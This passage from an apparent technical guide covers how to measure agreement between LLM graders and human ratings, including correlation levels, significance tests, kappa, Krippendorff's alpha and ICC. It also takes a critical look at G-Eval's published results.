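A dataset that includes both very good and very bad systems gives a grader many easy pairs to rank, but researchers mostly need to compare a new system with a slightly weaker one. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. When they calculated the system-level correlation using only pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE-1 had almost no relation to human judgments.

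The problem applies to LLM graders too. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search engines, warns that adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if a grader can't tell the best ones apart.

Correlation is also hard to interpret when few systems are ranked. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five recent LLM graders with human votes on the outputs of nine systems. On single comparisons, the graders' agreement with people beyond chance was weak, with a median kappa of 0.217. Yet two of them reached a tau of 0.889 when ranking the systems, reversing only 2 of the 36 pairs. Two others reached 0.667, and the last reached only 0.167. All five results were within the range expected from graders with the same error rates but random mistakes. With only nine systems, even a tau of 0.167 was not enough to tell whether a grader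 was biased toward particular systems or just noisy.

### Which measure is best at telling graders apart?

Gao and colleagues compared twelve measures of correlation, which combine four grouping levels with three coefficients. They used six sets of human ratings, divided by criterion and source into 30 subsets. The rated texts were summaries, translations, stories, dialogue replies and descriptions of data. They scored these texts with 32 automatic metrics. Fourteen were older metrics such as BLEU, and the other 18 used three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) with different rating scales and sampling settings.

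They ran two tests. For discriminative power, they took every pair of metrics and calculated a p-value for the difference between the two correlations with human ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two metrics were really equally good, so a measure that separates metrics well has a low average p-value. For ranking consistency, they split the inputs in half at random, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. Each cell below gives the average p-value (lower is better) and then the ranking consistency (higher is better):

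| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall (tau-b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.107, 0.774 | 0.118, 0.770 | 0.125, 0.753 |
| Input | 0.128, 0.768 | 0.150, 0.738 | 0.149, 0.739 |
| Item | 0.168, 0.653 | 0.180, 0.643 | 0.192, 0.618 |
| System | 0.136, 0.698 | 0.339, 0.485 | 0.381, 0.486 |

Global Pearson came first in both tests. Gao and colleagues rank the grouping levels, from best to worst, as global, input, item and system, and the coefficients as Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. The table has exceptions, mainly that system-level Pearson did better than any item-level measure. System-level rank correlations did badly, probably because there were so few systems to rank. Some datasets had only five, and with five systems and no ties, Kendall's tau can take only 11 values.

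Gao and colleagues also tested how each measure responds to score granularity, meaning the number of different scores a grader can give. In SummEval, the average of the three experts' ratings has 13 possible values. The researchers averaged 1 to 10 answers from each LLM grader, and averaging more answers made the scores finer. Most correlations rose, but those at the system level and those using Kendall's tau hardly changed. Averaging more answers also reduces random error, so this test can't isolate the effect of finer scores, but a simulation that changed only the number of possible scores gave similar results.

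Gao and colleagues expected finer scores to raise the correlation, and they treat it as a weakness in a measure when this doesn't happen. That seems harsh at the system level, where finer scores add little because a system's average over 100 articles can take hundreds of values even if each score is a whole number. With Kendall's tau, breaking a tie correctly may bring no net gain because the tau-b version reduces the penalty for ties.

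A metric can do well on the two main tests by measuring the wrong thing precisely. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella et al., 2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics, which lack information that any proper metric would need. One receives only the source sentence, not the translation, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. It can learn that some sentences are harder to translate than others, but it can't distinguish a good translation from a bad one.

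DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested this sentinel on English-to-German translations. Its global Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.262, which put it 13th out of 26 metrics and well ahead of BLEU at 0.149. Its input-level correlation was 0. The global correlation was higher because the sentinel could predict which sentences were hard, which doesn't help in choosing between translations of the same sentence.

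One proposed compromise is Pairwise Difference Pearson, which takes the difference in score between every two translations of the same sentence, pools these differences across all sentences, and calculates one Pearson correlation. The sentinel also scores 0 on this measure, but pooling avoids the unstable correlations that come from small groups. As with any Pearson correlation, a single extreme score can still distort the result.

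Pooling ratings can make a correlation more stable, but the correlation then also depends on how well the grader predicts which prompts and criteria get low ratings. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tested LLM graders on Russian texts, pooled its ratings by model and task because ties made Spearman's *ρ* unreliable in small groups.

### Testing whether one grader correlates better than another

Suppose two graders have correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 with the same human ratings. To choose between them on this basis, we need to test whether the difference between the correlations is significant. Graham and Baldwin explain that testing whether each correlation is significantly above zero doesn't work, because one can be significant and the other not even when the difference between them is well within chance.

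They recommended Williams's test, which takes into account that both graders scored the same texts. Let $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$ be the two graders' Pearson correlations with people, $r_{12}$ the correlation between the graders, and $n$ the number of texts. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(r_{13}-r_{23})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{13}+r_{23})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

with $K = 1 - r_{12}^2 - r_{13}^2 - r_{23}^2 + 2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}$. One compares it with a t distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. For 100 texts and correlations of 0.60 and 0.50, $t$ is 2.77 if the graders' scores correlate at 0.9, and only 1.09 if they correlate at 0.3. The usual threshold for significance is about 1.98. The more alike two graders are, the less likely it is that a given gap between them arose by chance.

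Williams's test needs a single correlation, so Chiang and Lee applied it to global Pearson correlations when they tested variants of G-Eval. The test also assumes that scores are normally distributed and that texts are independent, and neither is true in SummEval. The 16 summaries of each article have a lot in common, so the 1,600 summaries provide less evidence than 1,600 unrelated texts would.

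Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tried Williams's test on a difference they could be fairly sure was real. They compared ROUGE-1 with a weakened version that counted only a random share of each summary's words. Williams's test almost never detected the difference. It does better when correlations are high, as they often are in machine translation.

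A permutation test did best in the same experiment, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

1. put the two graders' scores on a common scale and calculate the difference between their correlations with people;
2. for each summary, toss a coin, and swap the two graders' scores if it lands heads;
3. recalculate the difference, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

To test whether two graders differ in how well they correlate with human ratings, one can randomly swap their scores on each summary, recompute the difference in correlation, and repeat this many times. If the graders are equally good, it shouldn't matter which grader gave which score. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the swapped scores give a larger difference than the real scores. Because summaries of the same article are similar, one can instead toss a single coin per article to decide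 whether to swap all 16 pairs of scores together.

A bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two graders' correlations with human ratings might vary with another sample of articles. For SummEval, each repetition draws 100 articles at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all 16 summaries of each. It then recalculates both graders' correlations and takes the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the better grader's lead is unlikely to be due to which articles were in the dataset.

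Resampling articles in this way treats the 16 systems as fixed, but people use graders on new systems as well as new articles, and the interval is then too narrow. Deutsch, Dror and Roth calculated 95% intervals for one metric on half the SummEval systems and articles, and checked how often they contained the correlation on the other half. At the system level, intervals from resampling only the articles contained it 70% of the time, and intervals from resampling both systems and articles contained it 98% of the time.

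The intervals for a single metric were very wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighboring words, the interval for system-level tau on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The researchers calculated that ROUGE-2 therefore puts between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. In their 2022 paper, they narrowed such intervals on SummEval by an average of 51% by running the metrics on all 11,490 articles in the test set instead of only the 100 with human ratings. The metrics' rankings of the systems then barely changed from one sample of articles to another. The human rankings still varied between samples, which more automatic scores can't fix.

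## When are percentage agreement, kappa, alpha or intraclass correlation the right measure?

Suppose people rate 100 texts and give 25 of them each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. A grader scores every text one point higher. Its correlation with the human ratings is 1, yet its score never matches theirs. Other measures of agreement give values in between or even below zero:

| Measure | Value for this grader |
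|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson, Spearman or tau-b) | 1.00 |
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | −0.27 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.69 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 |

Correlation is enough for ranking drafts, but the other measures matter when scores are held against a fixed pass mark.

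### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which people and the grader give the same label. It is easy to understand and suits labels such as pass and fail. On longer scales, researchers sometimes count scores within one point of each other as agreeing. By that count, the grader above would get 100%, and a grader that gave every text a 4 would agree with every human score of 3, 4 or 5.

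Some matches would occur even if the grader ignored the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = \sum_c h_c \, g_c$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the proportion of texts to which people and the grader give the same label. $h_c$ is the share of texts to which people give label $c$, and $g_c$ is the grader's share. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the proportion of texts on which they would match if both assigned labels at random in these same shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

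In both of these invented sets of 100 texts, people and the grader agree on 90:

| | Mostly passes | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the text | 85 | 45 |
| Only people pass it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 5 | 45 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each side passes 90 texts, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. Kappa's dependence on label frequency is called the prevalence effect.

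### Is the low kappa a defect or a warning?

The drop in kappa from 0.80 to 0.44 is justified if the grader's job is to catch bad texts. Of the texts that people failed, the grader caught 45 of 50 in the evenly split set but only 5 of 10 in the mostly passing set. A program that passed every text would also agree with people on 90% of the mostly passing set, but its kappa would be 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) recommends treating a chance-corrected figure as the main result for this kind of reason. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) chose kappa because they expected most answers to be "no". Their LLM graders answered seven yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies to messages that described delusions or hallucinations. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75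 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. On individual questions, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Critics argue that kappa overstates chance agreement when most texts deserve the same label. If 90% of the texts are good, two careful readers will each pass about 90% of them, and critics find it odd to put most of their agreement down to luck. The statistician Kilem Gwet argued that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, and proposed a coefficient called AC1. With two labels, AC1 replaces $p_e$ with $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average pass rate of the two sides. For the mostly passing set, AC1 is 0.88. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is $2p_o - 1$ for two labels, or 0.80 for both sets. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports AC1 and PABAK alongside raw agreement but omits kappa because its validation sets were deliberately skewed.

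Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If the grader had caught two more of the bad texts, its kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.59 in the mostly passing set, but only from 0.80 to 0.84 in the evenly split one. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real case in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 rated "yes" and one rated "no", but kappa was 0.18. Splitting the same 53 agreements into 27 and 26 raised kappa to 0.77.

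*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case in which one rater answered "yes" for all 100 items and the other for 98. They agreed on 98% of the items, but kappa was 0.00 because it is always 0 when only one of the two raters varies their answers. These ratings give almost no information about whether the raters would agree on which items are bad.

AC1 and PABAK are worse than kappa for testing a grader that has to catch failures, although kappa's critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove a grader is bad. On the mostly passing set, the program that passes everything gets an AC1 of 0.89 and a PABAK of 0.80, which is as good as the grader that caught half of the bad texts. It is better to collect more failing texts and report what share of them the grader catches and how many good texts it wrongly fails. Kappas shouldn't be compared across datasets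 with different mixes of labels. *Surgeons agree more on treatment recommendations than on classification* makes this point about ratings of bone fractures.

Readers can calculate chance agreement from percentage agreement ($p_o$) and kappa as $(p_o - \kappa)/(1 - \kappa)$. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and links the gap to one rating category dominating. The formula gives a chance agreement of 0.51. If the study used only two labels, an even split between them would give about the same value (0.50), so the gap would mostly reflect the ordinary correction for chance rather than one category dominating.

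### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

Plain kappa counts a 4 instead of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 instead of a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 \, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 \, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of texts that people score $i$ and the grader scores $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. For the grader that always adds a point, the average squared difference is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71.

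This value also depends on the mix of texts. If people had given half of them a 3 and half a 4, the same extra point would have produced a weighted kappa of only 0.33, because the scores would vary less relative to the error.

*NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to test graders of search results. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts rated 812 pairs of a query and a document, though no auditor rated all of them. They marked each document as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2) to the query. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, then rated the same pairs. Each model used two prompts, one asking for only a score and one asking for a short justification first, which made six graders.

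| Pair of raters | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two auditors | 0.55–0.73 |
| An auditor and a grader | 0.32–0.53 |
| Two graders | 0.63–0.91 |

The highest value, 0.91, was between GPT-5 mini's scores under the two prompts. High agreement among graders may just reflect shared tendencies, and here they were all more lenient than the auditors. Each auditor rated between 57% and 67% of the documents irrelevant, while GPT-5 mini rated just over a quarter irrelevant. Weighted kappa counts this difference as disagreement, and the least lenient graders tended to have the highest kappas.

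Generous grading matters less when the ratings are used only to compare search systems. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems with each grader's ratings and with the auditors' combined ratings. When they ranked the systems by nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents come first, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.81 to 0.92. It was lower, 0.79 to 0.87, when they ranked the systems only by how many of the top ten documents were relevant. Judging the graders by weighted kappa alone might have ruled out some that were good enough for some of these comparisons.

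### Krippendorff's alpha for several raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number, and it works when some ratings are missing, as long as each text has at least two. It compares the disagreement observed within texts with the disagreement expected from the whole pool of ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the pool. For nominal data (labels with no order), the disagreement is 1 if two labels differ and 0 if they match. On the mostly passing set, nominal alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa, so the prevalence effect applies to alpha too. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* notes that alpha is also close to Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, when no ratings are missing.

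*Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026) used nominal alpha to check a GPT-4o grader against two biologists. On 20 items, all three judged whether a planted error remained in a description of a biological pathway. Alpha was at least 0.90 for every pair of raters, which here means that each pair disagreed on at most one item. A harder task covered 27 reaction steps. When judging whether a text named the right starting molecules, the biologists had an alpha of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.49 with the grader. These values are rough because there were so few items, but the large gap led the researchers to find that the biologists had been stricter about some molecules and the grader about others.

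For ordinal data, such as scores from 1 to 5, the squared disagreement between scores $c$ and $k$ depends on how many ratings lie between them:

$$\delta^2(c,k) = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of times the raters used score $g$. In a pool of 100 ratings with two 1s, three 2s, five 3s, fifty 4s and forty 5s, the distance between a 4 and a 5 is 90 − 45 = 45, while the distance between a 1 and a 3 is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. Alpha squares these distances, so confusing a 4 with a 5 counts about 48 times as much as confusing a 1 with a 3. Ordinal alpha can therefore be very low when most ratings are near the top of the scale and raters disagree about which of the two highest scores to give.

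Ratings crowded in this way in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 analyzed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompts. Three senior law students each rated 30 pairs of analyses, with the court's own reasoning as a reference. They recorded whether each of four steps of legal reasoning was present, how comprehensive it was (1 to 5, or 0 if missing), and how concise the whole analysis was. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the analyses by the same protocol.

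| Criterion | Students' raw agreement | Students, chance-corrected | Alpha among the graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step present | 97% exact | Fleiss' kappa 0.14 | not reported |
| Comprehensiveness | 87% within one point | alpha 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 91% within one point | alpha 0.11 | 0.08 |

Raina and colleagues describe the students' agreement as strong and call their low values a known artifact of ratings that cluster together. The ratings did cluster, with average comprehensiveness between 3.95 and 4.45 for every prompt. But clustering also makes it easy for raters to land within one point of each other, so the 87% is weak evidence that the students could tell better analyses from worse ones.

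In the same paper, Raina and colleagues reason differently about GPT-5.4's predictions of the court's decisions, which were right 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt. They rightly give the model little credit, since always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. The students' 97% agreement on whether a step was present calls for the same caution, because nearly every step was present.

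The graders' alpha of 0.41 also does not show that they were more careful than the students. The graders reported more missing steps under the least detailed prompt (8%, compared with the students' 4%), and each missing step counts as 0. A few shared zeros among many 4s and 5s can raise alpha considerably. On conciseness, the graders' alpha was only 0.08. DeepSeek's scores averaged 0.44 points above the students' and Claude's 0.54 below, and alpha counts such differences in strictness as disagreement.

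### Intraclass correlation for numerical scores

G-Eval's weighted scores can be fractions such as 3.10 and 3.38, which would have to be rounded before calculating kappa. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes them as they are. It divides the variation in scores into three parts: differences between texts, differences in raters' overall strictness, and everything else. The version for absolute agreement is

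$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

With $k$ raters who all score the same $n$ texts, one can estimate it as

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_T - MS_E}{MS_T + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}$$

where $MS_T$, $MS_R$ and $MS_E$ are the mean squares for texts, raters and error in an analysis of variance. For the grader that always adds a point, these are 2.53, 50 and 0. The ICC is 2.53 / (2.53 + 0.02 × 50) = 0.72, nearly the same as quadratic-weighted kappa.

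The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the rater term, so it gives this grader a perfect 1. The ICC can also be calculated for a single rater or for the average of several, and the value for the average is usually higher. An ICC of 0.9 therefore means little unless the paper states which version it used. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning, specifies its version in full: two-way random effects, absolute agreement, single measures.

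Like kappa and alpha, the ICC falls when the texts differ little in quality, even if the grader's errors stay the same size, so it helps to report the errors in points as well. In the Brazilian study, DeepSeek's average error with the simpler prompt was +0.08 on the 0-to-2 scale, but its average absolute error was 0.46. Its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, which neither the average error nor a single agreement coefficient would show.

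### Why labels such as "substantial" are conventions

Many papers describe kappa values using bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977: up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, Landis and Koch described the bands as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper.

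The cutoffs at 0.60 and 0.80 are arbitrary. Reese and colleagues describe the kappa of 0.80 between their two human raters as "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another. *Annotated tweet data of mixed Wolof-French for detecting obnoxious messages* calls any alpha from 0.1 to 0.67 "low", so 0.65 would be low by that standard but substantial on the Landis and Koch scale.

The choice of coefficient can also change the label given to the level of agreement. In one comparison from *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate" agreement) and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1. Whether a given value is good enough depends on how serious the grader's mistakes would be.

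### Excluding ties raises agreement on preferences

When a grader compares two texts, it can prefer either one or call a tie. The best-known agreement figures of this kind come from 2023. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected answers from six models to the 80 two-part questions of a benchmark called MT-Bench. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers, and so did GPT-4. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. For the first part of the questions, the results were:

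| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| Two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The widely quoted 85% agreement leaves out 484 comparisons in which GPT-4 or the person had no clear preference. The two percentages imply that GPT-4 and people agreed on about a third of those, roughly the rate expected from random verdicts. Excluding ties removes many of the hardest comparisons, along with those in which GPT-4 contradicted itself.

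Excluding ties can make weak graders look nearly as good as strong ones. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time with ties included, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87%, 83% and 84%. Claude's 84% came from only 1,475 comparisons, which were probably easier overall than the 1,944 behind GPT-4's 87%.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer models on MT-Bench and found agreement of 79% to 85% without ties, but kappa of 0.38 to 0.51. Most of this gap probably arises because their kappa appears to include ties, which the agreement figures exclude. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common verdicts, correcting for chance would lower the figures by only about 7 to 11 points, not the 34 to 41 they found. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to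 about 65% agreement, close to GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

Counting a tie as agreement with any verdict raises the figure even more. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), this rule raised agreement between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on one set of comparisons from 30.5% to 86.5%. Other graders rarely call ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 did so in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons, so it often picked a winner where people saw none. Reporting agreement with ties included, along with how often each side calls a tie, shows whether either side calls ties often or hardly ever.

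### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Ranking texts or picking the best draft | Correlation or pairwise accuracy among texts with the same source |
| Making pass-or-fail decisions | Percentage agreement and kappa, with the share of failures caught |
| Matching one rater's scores on a short ordered scale | Quadratic-weighted kappa, with the average error |
| Comparing several raters, or ratings with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha, nominal for labels and ordinal for ordered scores |
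| Matching numerical scores, including fractions | ICC for absolute agreement, with the average error |
| Choosing between two texts | Agreement with ties included, with each side's tie rate |

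## How closely did G-Eval follow human ratings, and have the results been reproduced?

G-Eval's best-known result is an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings in SummEval, which Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 for the version that used GPT-4. They worked at the input level, comparing summaries of the same article. These are their Spearman correlations, with the averages as printed:

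| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.184 | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.290 | 0.205 |
| GPTScore (GPT-3.5) | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

ROUGE-2 was the best of the three ROUGE versions tested. With GPT-4, G-Eval beat UniEval by 0.121 on relevance but by only 0.007 on coherence. With GPT-3.5, it did worse on average than UniEval, which runs on a much smaller model.

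The comparison with GPTScore is the fairest test of form-filling, because both methods used the same version of GPT-3.5. G-Eval was ahead by 0.004 to 0.021 on three criteria and behind by 0.063 on consistency. The two methods seem roughly even, though Liu and colleagues count the result as evidence for form-filling. Most of G-Eval's main reported gain came from switching to GPT-4.

An early test, *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), also found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 outperformed the usual metrics. However, their scores correlated less with human ratings on better summaries, and they did poorly at distinguishing systems of similar quality.

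### Dialogue replies and factual consistency

On Topical-Chat, the figures for UniEval in the G-Eval paper are much lower than those in UniEval's own paper, *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*. Both sets are supposed to be Spearman correlations:

| | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, in the G-Eval paper | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
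| UniEval, in its own paper | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

If UniEval's own figures are right, GPT-4's average lead shrinks from 0.171 to 0.011, which is too little to mean much with 360 responses, and UniEval is ahead on coherence and groundedness. The Pearson correlations that Liu and colleagues printed also show a small gap, averaging 0.575 for GPT-4 and 0.552 for UniEval, with UniEval ahead on the same two criteria. These results don't support their claim that G-Eval "substantially surpasses" all earlier graders on this dataset.

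The low figures may come from a mix-up of coefficients, though this is only a guess. As Chiang and Lee pointed out, the table's column headings are Pearson and Spearman, but its caption names Spearman and Kendall. Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's *ρ*, so UniEval's four low numbers could be tau values listed under Spearman.

A method using a smaller model also outperformed G-Eval on one criterion. *DecompEval* (2023) describes a method in which a 3-billion-parameter model answers a yes-or-no question about each sentence before judging the whole reply. The method's Spearman correlation for groundedness was 0.659, higher than G-Eval's with either model, but it did worse than G-Eval on the other three criteria.

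On QAGS, the dataset of factual-consistency ratings, G-Eval's main rivals were UniEval and BARTScore (2021), which scores a summary by how probable the model BART finds it. Each cell gives Pearson's *r* and then Spearman's *ρ*:

| | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.735, 0.680 | 0.184, 0.159 |
| UniEval | 0.682, 0.662 | 0.461, 0.488 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.477, 0.516 | 0.211, 0.406 |
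| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.631, 0.685 | 0.558, 0.537 |

On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, GPT-4 ranked third of these four by Pearson and first by Spearman, where it led by only 0.005. These summaries copy more from their articles, which seems to suit BARTScore. On XSum, where summaries reword more, GPT-4 was clearly ahead by both coefficients. GPT-3.5 did worse than UniEval on both sets of summaries.

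### What did each part of the method add?

To see which parts of G-Eval mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the SummEval test. The average fell from 0.514 to 0.500 without the evaluation steps and to 0.502 without the probabilities. The published paper adds a bare prompt that only asked GPT-4 to score the summary from 1 to 5 on the criterion, without defining the criterion or giving steps. Its average was 0.479.

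These averages need checking, because several of them don't equal the mean of the four correlations in the same row. The fluency results also changed between versions. For the full method with GPT-4, fluency is 0.455 in the May 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues and 0.506 in the version published that December, but the average is 0.514 in both. Recalculating the averages from the printed correlations gives:

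| | Printed average | Mean of preprint row | Mean of published row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full method | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4, no probabilities | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4, no evaluation steps | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, bare prompt | 0.479 | not included | 0.465 |
| GPT-3.5, full method | 0.401 | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| GPT-3.5, no probabilities | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

Differences of 0.001 are due to rounding, but the others are not. The widely quoted average of 0.514 is not the mean of either row. It would be correct if the fluency correlation were 0.42, but we can't tell from arithmetic alone which number is wrong.

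Removing either the steps or the probabilities lowered GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings by 0.012 to 0.023, depending on which figures one uses. Both drops are small compared with the gap of more than 0.1 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The written criterion seems to matter more than the steps. In the published rows, removing it as well, which leaves the bare prompt, lowers the correlation by another 0.055. The bare prompt's printed average is slightly above UniEval's 0.474, but the mean calculated from its row is slightly below.

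Probabilities made a bigger difference with GPT-3.5, whose average was 0.06 higher with them than without.

Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the gaps attributed to the evaluation steps were under 0.02, and tested the steps again with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). These are their global Pearson correlations:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With evaluation steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
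| Without | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |

On SummEval, the steps raised the correlation with human ratings on three criteria and lowered it on fluency. All four differences were significant by Williams's test, though SummEval doesn't meet that test's assumptions. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference on three criteria and lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee's explanation is that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion, so they give the model little new information.

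### Do ties explain the higher Kendall's tau?

GPT-4 had a higher Kendall's tau without probability weighting than with it, with printed averages of 0.446 and 0.418. The means of the published rows are 0.462 and 0.443, which also favor the unweighted version. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to ties. Whole-number scores leave many pairs tied, and tau-b can be higher for them than for finer scores even when the finer scores are more informative.

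Suppose whole-number scores tied half of all pairs, people tied none, and the weighted scores kept the order of the pairs that weren't tied. Tau-b would then fall from 0.446 to 0.418 if the weighted scores ordered about 60% of the previously tied pairs the way people did. It would stay at 0.446 if they ordered 63% that way, and drop to 0.32 if they did no better than chance. So one would expect a small drop from finer scores that carry some real information.

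In the GPT-3.5 results, tau was 76% to 82% of Spearman's *ρ* with weighted scores, depending on the criterion, and 87% to 95% with whole-number scores. Ties would produce this kind of shift, so they are probably at least part of the explanation.

### Recalculating the published figures

Chiang and Lee took the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released, ran G-Eval's own code on them, and could not get the numbers in the paper. No new model calls were involved, so the results should have been identical. These are the values of Kendall's tau:

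| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.433 |
| Recalculated by Chiang and Lee | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 |
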